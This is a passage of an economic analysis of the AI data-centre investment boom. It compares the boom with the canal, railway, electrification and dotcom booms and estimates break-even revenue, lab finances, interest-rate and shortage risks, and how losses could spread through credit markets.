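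Customers may stay with a supplier even when a better one exists. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, consider this the most likely outcome. They argue that switching becomes expensive once businesses have built a model into their software and procedures, and they compare the result to Google's position in search. This is plausible for a bank that has spent two years connecting an AI system to its records, but less so for a programmer who can change models from a menu.

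The evidence therefore does not show that AI models are a winner-take-most market today. This weakens the BIS's argument less than it might seem, because the race depends on what executives believe when they commit the money. The race also does not require a winner, since firms overbuild whenever part of what they gain by expanding comes from their rivals. If the five firms in the textbook contest shared the $2 trillion in proportion to their spending, each would face the same calculation and still spend $320 billion. Each would receive $400 billion of revenue for certain instead of a one-in-five chance of the full $2 trillion.

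Close competition reduces overbuilding. If a company can catch up cheaply, as DeepSeek seemed to, outspending it brings less of an advantage. Contest theory represents this by making a firm's chance of winning proportional to its spending raised to a power, r. Total spending is then rV(n − 1)/n. The original example had r = 1. At r = ½, a firm that spends four times as much as a rival is only twice as likely to win, and the five firms spend $0.8 trillion instead of $1.6 trillion.

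If AI companies each build in the belief that spending will buy a lasting lead, and learn only afterwards that it doesn't, they will end up with a lot of capacity and nearly identical products. Since they have already paid for the chips, any price above the cost of running them is better than leaving them idle. Prices could then fall so far that revenue covers electricity and staff but not construction. Customers would benefit greatly from the low prices, but investors who paid for a future monopoly would do badly.

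### Users' gains and investors' losses

Customers' gains could in principle outweigh what investors lose. In the textbook example, the five firms spent $1.6 trillion and earned $1 trillion. Whether society as a whole lost depends on how much the service was worth to the people who used it. Leaving out running costs:

| $ trillion | Users value the service at 1.3 | Users value the service at 1.8 |
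|---|---|---|
| Investors' result (revenue of 1.0, less 1.6 spent) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Users' gain (value, less 1.0 paid) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Society's result | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Graph 11.B corresponds to the first row of figures. It counts the sector's revenue but not the value users get from AI beyond what they pay, so a negative surplus in the chart does not prove that society would have been better off without the investment. The estimate of 1.5 times the efficient level is broader, because *The AI investment race* compares investment with the technology's returns to society.

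Even large gains for users would not prevent a financial crisis. A hospital that gets cheap AI does not share the benefit with the fund that lent money for the data centre. If the borrower cannot repay, the fund loses money however useful the data centre has been. User benefits are a good reason to doubt that the boom is wasteful, but they do little to address the BIS's concern about credit.

Spare capacity left by an AI bust may stay useful for less time than it did after earlier busts. Kshirsagar and Chen point out that the telecom crash of 2001 left behind long-lived equipment, which new companies could buy cheaply. AI chips have short useful lives, so Kshirsagar and Chen expect spare capacity to help new competitors much less. That may be too pessimistic, since the buildings and power connections will last much longer than the chips.

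### How much depends on the calibration

The direction of the BIS's result is more reliable than its size. In almost any model where companies gain partly at each other's expense, they invest more than would be best for them as a group. It is less certain that they also invest more than is best for society, because a company considering a new data centre ignores some benefits to users as well as the losses to its rivals. Which of these is larger depends on the numbers used in the model.

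The most important of these may be the elasticity of demand, since changing it moves the estimate from 1.5 to three. Nobody knows how people will respond to AI prices in 2030. Recent experience suggests that demand is elastic, which supports the lower estimate, because the labs' revenue has grown very quickly while the price of a given level of ability has fallen. But the models also improved over the same period, so some of the growth came from customers buying AI for things it could not do before, rather than because it was cheaper.

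The historical evidence used to calibrate the model is also uncertain. AI has not yet had an investment bust, so the June report's version relies partly on earlier technology booms to estimate what one might look like. Company accounts can show how much the firms have borrowed, but not how cheaply they would have to sell their chips in a crisis.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, interpret much the same spending more hopefully. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and were on course to roughly double that in 2026. They argue that the firms would risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grew to match. They therefore use the rise in investment to work out how large a productivity boom to assume in their model.

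If companies are spending partly to keep up with each other, this method will overstate the expected boom. If executives have good reasons for optimism, the efficient level of investment is higher than the BIS model assumes and the excess is smaller. A justified boom and a wasteful race could produce the same capital spending, so better evidence would come from how fully companies use their new data centres and what happens to a company that stops matching its rivals' budgets. If that company keeps its customers, much of its rivals' spending was probably unnecessary.

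## What earlier technology booms show

In the June report, the BIS economists compared the AI boom with four earlier ones: American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. They wrote that each began with a genuine breakthrough and drew in more capital than commercial returns could justify, and that investment eventually reversed, "inducing economy-wide recessions". Investors lost heavily in all four cases, but it is much less clear that falling technology investment caused all four recessions, which ranged from very mild to the worst in American history.

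### Canals and state debt

New York State completed the Erie Canal in 1825, linking the Hudson River to the Great Lakes, and it made so much money that other states copied it. *Canal Investment, 1815-1860* (Cranmer, 1960) estimates that Americans spent $3.5 million on canals in 1835 and $14.3 million, or roughly 1% of the country's output, in 1840. By 1843, spending had fallen to $1.0 million. The canals of the 1820s were by far the most profitable and lasted longest. In the later wave, builders moved into the thinly settled West, and state governments put up almost 70% of the money.

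The states borrowed heavily to do this, often from foreigners. *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, 2004) puts their debt in 1841 at $198 million, about a third of it borrowed to invest in banks. In 1836 Indiana's legislature authorized $10 million of borrowing, which would cost $500,000 a year in interest, when the state's whole budget was about $50,000.

Wallis, Sylla and Grinath explain in *Land, Debt, and Taxes* why lenders agreed. Indiana expected to have 15 million taxable acres by 1841. At $7.50 an acre, the land was worth about $112 million, and a 0.4% tax would raise $450,000 a year. Taxes on other property could cover the rest. But land prices depended partly on the canals. When Indiana, Illinois and Michigan had to stop construction in 1839, land values fell, which reduced the expected tax revenue. At half the price and the same tax rate, Indiana's land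 would have raised only $225,000 a year.

Eight states and the Territory of Florida defaulted in 1841 and 1842. Grinath, Wallis and Sylla (1997) found in *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure* that Maryland and Pennsylvania resumed payment, with back interest, as soon as they enacted a property tax. Five others refused to repay some or all of what they owed. Wallis and colleagues link all five refusals to borrowing for banks, so canals did not cause all of the lenders' losses. The canals also had lasting value for landowners, since access to a canal or river roughly doubled the price of farmland.

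Economic historians disagree about how much harm the canal bust did. *What Caused the Crisis of 1839?* blames state borrowing and the collapse of the building projects for four years of deflation and depression. Kim and Wallis, in *The Market for American State Government Bonds*, similarly found strong evidence that the crises of 1839 and 1842 began in the United States and spread to Britain. An older explanation is that the trouble began when the Bank of England tightened credit.

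The depression may also have been much shorter than four years. The traditional dates came largely from newspapers, which tended to confuse falling prices with falling production. *An Improved Annual Chronology of U.S. Business Cycles since the 1790's* (Davis, 2005) uses figures for physical output instead and finds that industrial production fell only between 1839 and 1840. Cranmer estimates that national canal spending did not start to fall until 1841, when industry was already growing again. Neither source is conclusive, because Cranmer had to estimate the timing of about a fifth of the spending, and Davis's index leaves out farming, which was then more than half of the economy.

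### Railways and the crisis of 1847

The British railway boom was much larger. Companies spent about £44 million on construction in 1847, nearly as much as the national government's budget, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts peak railway spending at 7% of GDP and half of all British investment.

Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. They typically paid a small deposit for each share and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on, so building continued long after the excitement had ended. Speculation peaked in 1845, but spending peaked in 1847 and was still higher in 1850 than in any year before 1845. By then, companies had spent so much that finishing a line and earning a little seemed better than abandoning it. Charlotte Brontë's shares in one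 railway originally cost £50 each, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849.

A financial panic struck Britain in October 1847, partly because the railways had absorbed so much of the country's savings. Bad harvests in 1845 and 1846 also contributed, because Britain paid for imported grain with gold and the Bank of England raised interest rates to protect its reserves. Grain merchants then failed when a better harvest brought prices down. Railway investment peaked in 1847, so a fall in it cannot have started the crisis, although the later decline probably slowed the recovery.

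In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, says that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did during Britain's railway bubble in the 1840s. But he says the bubble left Britain with a badly designed rail network that still causes problems, whereas much of Europe planned its lines centrally.

Britain's railway boom of the 1860s was about as large as the one in the 1840s but relied much more on borrowing by railway companies and their contractors. Overend, Gurney, a London finance house involved in this lending, failed in May 1866 and set off one of the worst banking panics of the century. The BIS did not include this episode, though it resembles the debt-financed parts of the AI boom more closely than the 1840s boom does.

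### Electrification and the Great Depression

In the 1920s American factories replaced steam power with electric motors. Electricity supplied about half of their mechanical power in 1919 and more than three quarters in 1929. Investors bought shares in utilities through holding companies, which often owned other holding companies and borrowed at each level.

Samuel Insull's utility empire, which collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors, was built from layers of holding companies that borrowed to buy the companies below them. Suppose a power company has $100 million of assets and $50 million of debt. A holding company buys all its shares for $50 million, half of it borrowed, and a second holding company buys the first for $25 million, again borrowing half. The investors at the top now control $100 million of assets with $12.5 million of their own money, and they lose all of it if the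 assets fall 12.5% in value. Insull's power stations kept running after the collapse, and by the mid-1930s Americans were using more electricity than in 1929.

The end of the electrification boom is the BIS's weakest example of a technology bust causing a recession. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but few economists attribute much of that to electrification. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates before the crash and then let thousands of banks fail while the money supply shrank by about a third. Other explanations emphasize the gold standard, which spread the slump between countries. House building had also been declining for several years before 1929.

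### Why the dotcom crash spared the banks

The boom of the late 1990s fits the BIS's account best. Investors bought shares in internet companies, many of them unprofitable, while telecom companies borrowed to build networks. Odlyzko estimates that the two biggest mistakes, long-distance fibre in the United States and licences for mobile internet in Europe, each cost on the order of 100 billion dollars or euros.

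The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index peaked in March 2000 and eventually fell 78%. Businesses cut their spending on computers and networks, and the economy was in recession from March to November 2001. Output fell by less than 1%, but unemployment kept rising until 2003.

Telecom lenders suffered much more than the economy did. WorldCom, which had about $41 billion of debt, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, and its main bondholders recovered roughly 36 cents on the dollar. Equipment makers such as Lucent lost money on their loans to customers. Yet only about 15 American banks failed in 2001 and 2002 combined.

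One reason is that shareholders bore most of the losses. A household whose shares fall by 78% is poorer, but it can still repay its mortgage if it did not borrow to buy the shares. Pension funds, insurers and investment funds held much of the telecom debt as bonds. Banks usually shared the largest loans among themselves. If 50 banks split a $10 billion loan equally, each could lose at most $200 million of it.

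The banks' other business also held up. Inflation was low enough for the Federal Reserve to cut its rate to 1.75% by the end of 2001, and house prices kept rising. Mortgages, which were at the centre of the 2008 crisis, were still safe.

The unused fibre later carried internet traffic for companies that had bought it cheaply. Customers usually get most of the benefit of new technology, even without a crash. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies kept only 3.7% of the value of new ideas in the United States between 1948 and 2001.

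### The problem with Graph 11.C

The BIS economists illustrated the comparison with a chart, Graph 11.C, which shows investment in each boom as a multiple of its level in a low year beforehand. Canal spending, for example, rose to about four times its 1835 level. The five lines measure very different things, as the BIS lists in its notes:

| Boom | What the line measures | Starting year |
|---|---|---|
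| Canals | Spending on canal construction in the United States | 1835 |
| Railways | All investment in Great Britain, after inflation | 1843 |
| Roaring 20s | All private fixed investment in the United States | 1921 |
| Dotcom | American private investment in information-processing equipment and software | 1995 |
| AI | Capital expenditure of the AI hyperscalers | 2023 |

The size of a boom on the chart depends heavily on whether the line tracks spending on the new technology or all investment. For example, a country might invest $100 billion a year, $5 billion of it in a new technology. If spending on the technology quadruples to $20 billion and nothing else changes, a line for that spending shows a multiple of 4, while a line for all investment shows 1.15. The canal and AI lines track spending on the technology. The railway and 1920s lines track all investment, so the 1920s line does not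 isolate electrification.

The choice of starting year also affects how large a boom looks. Americans had spent $7.5 million on canals in 1830, so measured from that year, spending did not double during the boom. The British line and the 1920s American line both start from unusually low levels, because a deep depression had reduced total British investment in the early 1840s and the United States was in recession in 1921.

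A boom's size is clearer relative to the economy of its time. British railway investment peaked at about 7% of GDP, while the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend a little over 2% of GDP in 2026.

### Booms that ended better

The BIS economists chose four booms that ended badly, so their examples cannot show how often technology booms end that way. The research they could draw on has the same bias. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *This time is different* that books on investment manias mostly cover the ones that collapsed, and he describes a large one that paid off.

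At the height of Britain's first railway mania, in the 1830s, investors committed over 8% of a year's GDP to new lines, and because of cost overruns they eventually spent about twice that. Shares supplied roughly three quarters of the money. Share prices crashed, and the boom looked like a failure in January 1840, when a group of major lines, excluding the three best, had a market value of £14.9 million, compared with the £18.0 million shareholders had put in.

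The investors kept building through financial panics and a depression, and the lines then became profitable. Dividends on established railways rose from 4.3% of the money invested in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, when long-term government bonds yielded about 3%. This success helped persuade people to invest in the much worse railways of the 1840s, just as the Erie Canal's success had encouraged the building of weaker canals.

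The United States had a long transport boom soon after the canal bust. Davis and Weidenmier (2017), in *America's First Great Moderation*, found that industrial production did not fall in any year from 1841 to 1856, and grew by nearly 8% a year on average. They credit this mainly to investment in ships, locomotives and railways. The boom began in the same year that states started to default on their canal and bank debts.

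Even that boom was followed by a recession, from 1856 to 1858. But Davis counts 21 American recessions between 1796 and 1914, or one every five or six years. A recession was therefore likely soon after any boom that lasted a few years, whether or not the boom caused it. To show that technology booms are especially dangerous, the BIS would need evidence that recessions after them are more frequent or deeper than would otherwise be expected.

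A technology bust can also happen without a recession. New drilling methods made it possible to extract oil and gas from shale, and American companies borrowed heavily to do so. After the oil price fell in 2014, they cut their investment by more than half and over a hundred producers went bankrupt within a few years, but the American economy kept growing.

### Funding, timing and severity

These cases support the BIS's concern about who finances the boom, because the damage from a bust depends on who lent the money as well as how much was borrowed. American banks survived the collapse of telecom companies that had borrowed heavily. The panics of 1866 and the early 1930s were worse because financial firms that had themselves borrowed were in trouble. Often their lenders could demand their money back at once. If an AI company defaults on bonds owned by a pension fund, the outcome may resemble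 the telecom bust of 2002. If the lender is a fund that depends on bank credit, the losses could spread further.

Earlier booms are a weaker guide to timing. In the 1840s, railway construction peaked two years after the speculation did, because shareholders were already committed to paying for it. AI companies' long purchase contracts could likewise keep data-centre spending high for a while after share prices fall. That would delay the harm to builders and chip makers but add to the unused capacity. The 1830s railways show that a fall in share prices need not mean the investment has failed.

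The outcomes of earlier booms vary too widely to support a forecast of how severe an AI bust would be. American output fell by less than 1% in one of the BIS's examples and by more than a quarter in another, and central banks' actions explain much of the difference. AI also may not be like any of these earlier technologies. Odlyzko told Harford that he was unimpressed by comparisons with the railways, because people in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

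## What could turn the boom into a bust

In the June report, the BIS economists described three things that could end the AI boom by making its funders stop paying for it: disappointing returns, higher interest rates, and shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. Returns matter most, because a company with strong revenue can cope with an expensive loan or a late power connection, while a data centre that never earns back its cost loses money even if the loan was cheap. By the autumn of 2026, cloud revenue was growing about fast enough to justify that year's spending, but much of the future business depended on two AI labs, one of which, OpenAI, had reportedly stopped growing.

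### How disappointment would reach the builders

The BIS economists wrote that disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing". This would probably start with the labs. A lab that misses its revenue target may have to sell its next shares at a lower price or raise less money. It then has less to spend on computing power and asks its cloud provider to deliver less or deliver later. The provider loses part of its backlog, lenders who were counting on that backlog become more cautious, and the provider cancels data centres it has not yet started. Construction can therefore fall sharply before anybody defaults.

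OpenAI may have taken the first of these steps. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own plan. It was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it wanted. It expects to use $45 billion of cash this year. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash, it would last almost three years at this rate, giving OpenAI time to recover.

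### What $1 trillion has to earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue would count as disappointing. Suppose companies borrow $1 trillion at 6% interest and spend it in the proportions Fitzgerald reports for Alphabet, with 65% going on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. Alphabet expects the equipment to last six years and the data centres between seven and 40, so the example uses six and 20. The equal yearly payment that repays a cost C with interest at rate r over n years is:

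C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

This comes to $132 billion a year for the equipment and $31 billion for the data centres, or $163 billion in total. Assuming 60% of revenue remains after electricity, staff and other running costs, the companies need $271 billion of revenue a year to break even. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made an operating profit of 39% of sales in the third quarter of 2026, and Google Cloud made 36%, but those margins are lower than 60% because they are calculated after depreciation.

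| Assumptions | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| Base case | $271bn |
| Interest rate of 9% instead of 6% | $305bn |
| Equipment lasts four years instead of six | $363bn |
| 40% of revenue remains instead of 60% | $407bn |
| All three changes together | $597bn |

The result depends more on margins and on how long the chips last than on the interest rate. It also covers only one round of spending. If the industry invests $1 trillion a year for six years, it will need about $1.6 trillion of yearly revenue by the end. Goswami cites a similar estimate that the consulting firm Bain reached using a different method. Bain estimates that the industry will need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short even if businesses reinvested everything AI saved them.

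### Cloud sales

The three largest cloud companies are growing quickly, according to the quarterly figures in Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*. Multiplied by four to give a yearly rate, they are:

| Yearly rate of sales | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $132bn | $184bn | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $90bn | $133bn | 48% |
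| Google Cloud | $61bn | $123bn | 103% |
| Total | $282bn | $440bn | 56% |

The combined cloud sales of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rose by about $157 billion. The three companies plan to spend roughly $590 billion on capital investment in 2026, which in the base case would need about $160 billion of new yearly revenue to break even. If their cloud sales rise by the same amount over the next year, the 2026 spending will roughly break even.

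The comparison has errors in both directions. Some of the capex pays for Amazon's warehouses or replaces old servers, so it does not need new cloud revenue. But some of the new revenue comes from ordinary cloud services or from data centres the companies rent, and AI computing may leave the companies a smaller margin. The revenue needed is also rising. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the same three companies will spend $790 billion in 2027, which would require about $214 billion of new revenue.

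Amazon told investors in October that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That would add about $177 billion to AWS's yearly sales, enough in the base case to pay for $650 billion of capex. Amazon's capex for 2026 and 2027 combined will probably be less than that.

By Goswami's count, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta invested about $560 billion in AI in 2024 and 2025 and earned roughly $35 billion in revenue from it.

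### OpenAI and Anthropic

Part of the cloud companies' revenue comes from the labs, which must get the money from their own customers or investors. Anthropic's accounts are much easier to check than OpenAI's because it published them to sell shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

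Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed the $5 billion it spent renting computing power at short notice, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares became more valuable as the company did.

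| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | About $50bn (end of November) | $68bn (third quarter times four) |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $13.5bn | $0.6bn |
| Funds available | $130bn, according to Fortune's source | $146.6bn, including a credit line |
| Share listing | Planned for 2027 | November 2026, raising $81bn |

*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) is the source for OpenAI's operating loss and the size of Anthropic's listing. The revenue figures are not strictly comparable because OpenAI has not explained how it calculates its annualized revenue.

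The two labs together earn about $118 billion a year, less than half of what $1 trillion of capex needs in the base case. Adding this to the cloud companies' sales would count some of the money twice, because the labs pay much of it to those companies.

OpenAI's two flat months look less alarming beside its earlier targets. According to Goswami, it needed about $200 billion of revenue in 2030 to become profitable, so it had to grow 59% a year from $20 billion at the end of 2025. On that path it would have reached $32 billion by now, and it is well ahead. But its spending promises are much larger than its revenue. In late 2025 they came to more than $1.4 trillion over eight years, or about $175 billion a year.

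The slowdown may also have more to do with OpenAI than with demand for AI. Forlini reports that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, disappointed some early testers, while Google's new model was gaining customers and Anthropic was doing well with businesses. If customers are moving from one lab to another, the data centres stay busy. But Landymore reports that insiders blamed the slowdown on existing customers not increasing their spending, which would be a worse sign for the industry. Anthropic's published figures stop in September, before OpenAI's revenue levelled off, so they don't show which explanation is right. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic's growth was probably picking up again in the fourth quarter.

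Anthropic also depends on continued growth. It owes $70.7 billion under its purchase and lease agreements in the year from October 2026, slightly more than its annualized revenue. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of its revenue comes from charging for the amount of text and data its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Its revenue would therefore fall quickly if customers used its models less.

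### Strong demand from a few buyers

The best evidence that the investment will pay off is that customers want more computing power than the industry can supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Azure's growth rose from 43% to 48% in one quarter, and Microsoft expected 49 to 50% in the next (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期*). Google's Gemini app alone has a billion users.

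The technology is also improving fast. In 2023, AI models mostly answered questions and drafted text. They now often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and businesses may pay far more for finished work than for a chatbot subscription.

Sceptics reply that the cloud companies' large backlogs depend on a few customers. Microsoft's backlog of signed business was $677 billion at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier. OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and Anthropic's promise to buy $45 billion could make up more than 40% of that, though any services already delivered would reduce the share. Microsoft's backlog did not grow during the quarter, and its new bookings were 12% lower than a year before. Google Cloud's backlog passed $500 billion in July, according to 财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026), and Anthropic's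 minimum purchases from Google equal nearly a quarter of that amount.

Wachter and Wachter's 2027 forecast has the same weakness. They base Amazon's share partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use a combined 7 gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips. If either lab needs less, Amazon will lose expected revenue and part of its reason to build.

A shortage can also exaggerate demand, because buyers who fear missing out may order more than they need. This happened with internet equipment in 2000, when customers of Cisco, the leading supplier, had placed duplicate orders. After they cancelled the duplicates, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Goswami notes that companies that buy their own AI chips often use well under half of the capacity, even while the newest chips are scarce.

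### When the same work costs 13 times less

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. Both people who expect a bust and people who don't can cite this finding.

Suppose customers buy a million tasks a year at $13 each, and a year later each task costs $1. Demand would have to grow 13-fold for the industry's revenue to stay at $13 million. If customers now want 20 million tasks, revenue rises to $20 million, but if they want only five million, it falls to $5 million.

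Optimists think the fall in cost opens up uses that were far too expensive before, such as having AI check every contract a company has signed. Cheaper tasks need not hurt data centre owners either. If the cost of a task falls because each chip does 13 times as much work, owners earn as much per chip as before, provided customers want all that work.

Pessimists point to customers whose needs stay the same. A company that uses AI to sort its email may be satisfied with last year's quality at a thirteenth of the price. AI labs then have to keep releasing better models to maintain their income, and competitors can soon match each one. If efficiency improves faster than demand grows, the industry will also have more chips than it needs.

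Anthropic's accounts support the optimists so far. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so higher usage added roughly ten times as much as lower prices took away. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, which suggests that other labs won't automatically see the same result.

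### Why large time savings become small productivity gains

AI companies can keep raising their revenue only if AI is worth more to their customers than it costs. The BIS economists cited time savings of 20 to 50% on single tasks, but savings of that size can still produce gains of less than 1% a year for whole economies. If AI saves 30% of the time on tasks that make up a quarter of all work, and half of employers adopt it over ten years, the economy saves 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 4%, of its working time, which is less than 0.4% a year.

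Aldasoro and colleagues collected estimates in July with a median of about 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. They found that many firms were still experimenting with AI and were unsure about its costs, regulation and reliability. Adoption seems to be spreading, though. Goswami cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 78% of businesses used AI in at least one function, up from 55% in 2023. JPMorgan's coding assistant made its engineers 10 to 20% more productive, a useful gain but smaller than many single-task studies found.

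Gains of half a percentage point a year could in principle pay for the data centres. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so six years of such gains everywhere would add about $3.6 trillion to yearly output. To earn the $1.6 trillion in the earlier calculation, AI companies would have to collect about 45% of that, far more than the few percent that the creators of earlier inventions usually kept. AI companies could also take revenue from existing products, as chatbots may be doing with web search, but then some of Google's new revenue would only replace what it had lost.

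Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold for the spending they forecast for 2027 to break even. That rise alone would add 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030, while the median estimate implies about 2. The companies are therefore investing as though the usual estimates are too low.

The gains from AI may prove larger than the task studies cited by the BIS suggest, because several of them date from 2023 and 2024 and tested assistants far less capable than today's. There are also early signs of larger effects. The BIS found that American industries with more exposure to AI had raised their productivity faster and hired fewer people than others. This is only a correlation, and those industries may have been changing for other reasons. Even if the gains eventually prove large, they could come too late for companies with loans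 to repay.

### Higher interest rates

Higher interest rates would rarely make a good data centre unprofitable. In the break-even calculation, a rise from 6% to 9% increased the revenue needed by only 13%. The greater danger is that the companies could struggle to raise money.

Investors value a company by what its future profits are worth today, and higher rates reduce the value of distant profits most. If investors require a return of 9% instead of 8%, a $100 profit expected next year loses about 1% of its present value, but one expected in ten years loses about 9%. AI labs promise most of their profits far in the future, so higher rates could make their shares fall a lot. The labs would then raise less money by selling shares, which would especially matter to OpenAI because it plans to list in 2027.

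Higher interest rates would also hurt borrowers. A neocloud that has to refinance at a higher rate may stop expanding, and investors who can earn more on safe government bonds have less reason to lend to it. By late May, after the energy shock, investors expected central banks in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada to raise rates.

Even the largest companies are now vulnerable to a loss of outside funding. Alphabet's third-quarter capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). If companies could no longer sell stock or debt, Alphabet could still pay for most of its spending from its own business, but a company that depends on outside money for nearly everything would have to stop building.

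### Shortages of power, chips and grid equipment

A data centre needs chips, a building, a power supply and a connection to the grid, and a delay in any of them can leave the rest idle. For a $10 billion site financed at 6%, a year's delay costs $600 million in interest. If $6.5 billion of servers have already arrived, they also lose one of their expected six years of use, worth another $1.1 billion. Lenders who see this happen may refuse to finance the next site until it has a guaranteed power supply.

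Some of these shortages will last for years. Before the war in Iran, makers of gas turbines for export terminals had three to five years of orders waiting. Data-centre developers also want turbines to generate their own electricity. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also interrupted supplies of helium from Qatar, which chip factories need for cleaning and cooling. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, but factories have no good substitute. Some large Asian technology companies said they had enough in stock to avoid immediate problems.

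Shortages alone are more likely to slow the boom than to end it. Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter because other companies delivered capacity late, yet Azure's growth accelerated. Scarcity keeps data centres full and prices high, and it limits how much companies can build. A sudden loss of supply, such as a long halt in advanced chip production, would be different because suppliers and builders would lose income at once.

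### Contracts signed during a shortage

Shortages also push companies into the long contracts that worried the BIS economists. Anthropic, for example, has a reason to commit for longer because its short-term computing power "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals.

Suppose a lab can rent capacity for $130 million a year at short notice, or for $100 million a year on a five-year contract. If demand collapsed after two years, the market price of that capacity would fall to $50 million a year and the lab would need only half of it. Under the contract, the lab would rent out the other half at the new price.

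| Cost over five years | Demand holds up | Demand falls after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting year by year | $650m | $335m |
| Five-year contract | $500m | $425m |

The contract saves the lab $150 million if demand holds up and costs it an extra $90 million if demand falls. The lab should sign unless it thinks a fall is more than about 62% likely. The same reasoning applies to every other lab, so most of them will sign.

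When demand falls, the companies that contracted for computing capacity will all have some to rent out at the same time, which pushes the price down further. Their suppliers have used the contracts to justify ordering more chips and buildings, many of which will arrive after the fall. A lab that cannot afford its payments will try to renegotiate, and the supplier must then accept less money or lose the customer. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has commitments extending past 2031, so the strain could last for years.

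### Investors since June

None of the three triggers had stopped the boom by early December, and Amazon and Alphabet still planned to spend more in 2027. But investors had begun to sell shares in companies whose spending outpaced their results. Alphabet's shares fell more than 3% in July after it raised its capex forecast. In late October they fell almost 13% in a day, cutting its market value by $500 billion, although Google Cloud's sales had doubled. Spending was only part of the reason for the fall. Growth in search revenue had also slowed to 12%, from 17% the quarter before, and investors feared that AI was taking search customers.

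Amazon's shares fell about 7% late the same day, after it reported that its free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion. Microsoft's shares rose; it had spent less than expected and still had plenty of cash coming in. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide between the big spenders. Oracle's shares rose as much as 13% when it promised positive free cash flow from the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, lower capital spending the year after, and no more than $20 billion of additional financing before its 2030 fiscal year.

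Investors were still willing to fund companies with strong growth. Anthropic's listing in November was the largest in history and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized revenue. By 4 December its shares were 45% above the listing price. That day, after the reports about OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, though a difficult Senate hearing the day before had also hurt Nvidia's. Anthropic's shares barely moved, which suggests that investors saw the news more as a problem for OpenAI and its suppliers than as a sign of weak demand for AI.

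## How losses would spread through credit markets

According to the BIS, an AI bust would first hurt the companies that borrowed to supply the hyperscalers, and lenders might then pull back from borrowers that have nothing to do with AI.

### From cancelled orders to missed payments

The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. If they cut that by a quarter, their suppliers would lose at least $180 billion of orders a year. In the June report, BIS economists singled out engineering, procurement and construction contractors, which design and build data centres and buy the equipment for them, because their balance sheets are comparatively weak.

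Suppose a contractor has revenue of $1 billion a year. Labour and materials cost 80% of that. Offices and permanent staff cost another $100 million however much work it has, and it pays 8% interest on $500 million of debt.

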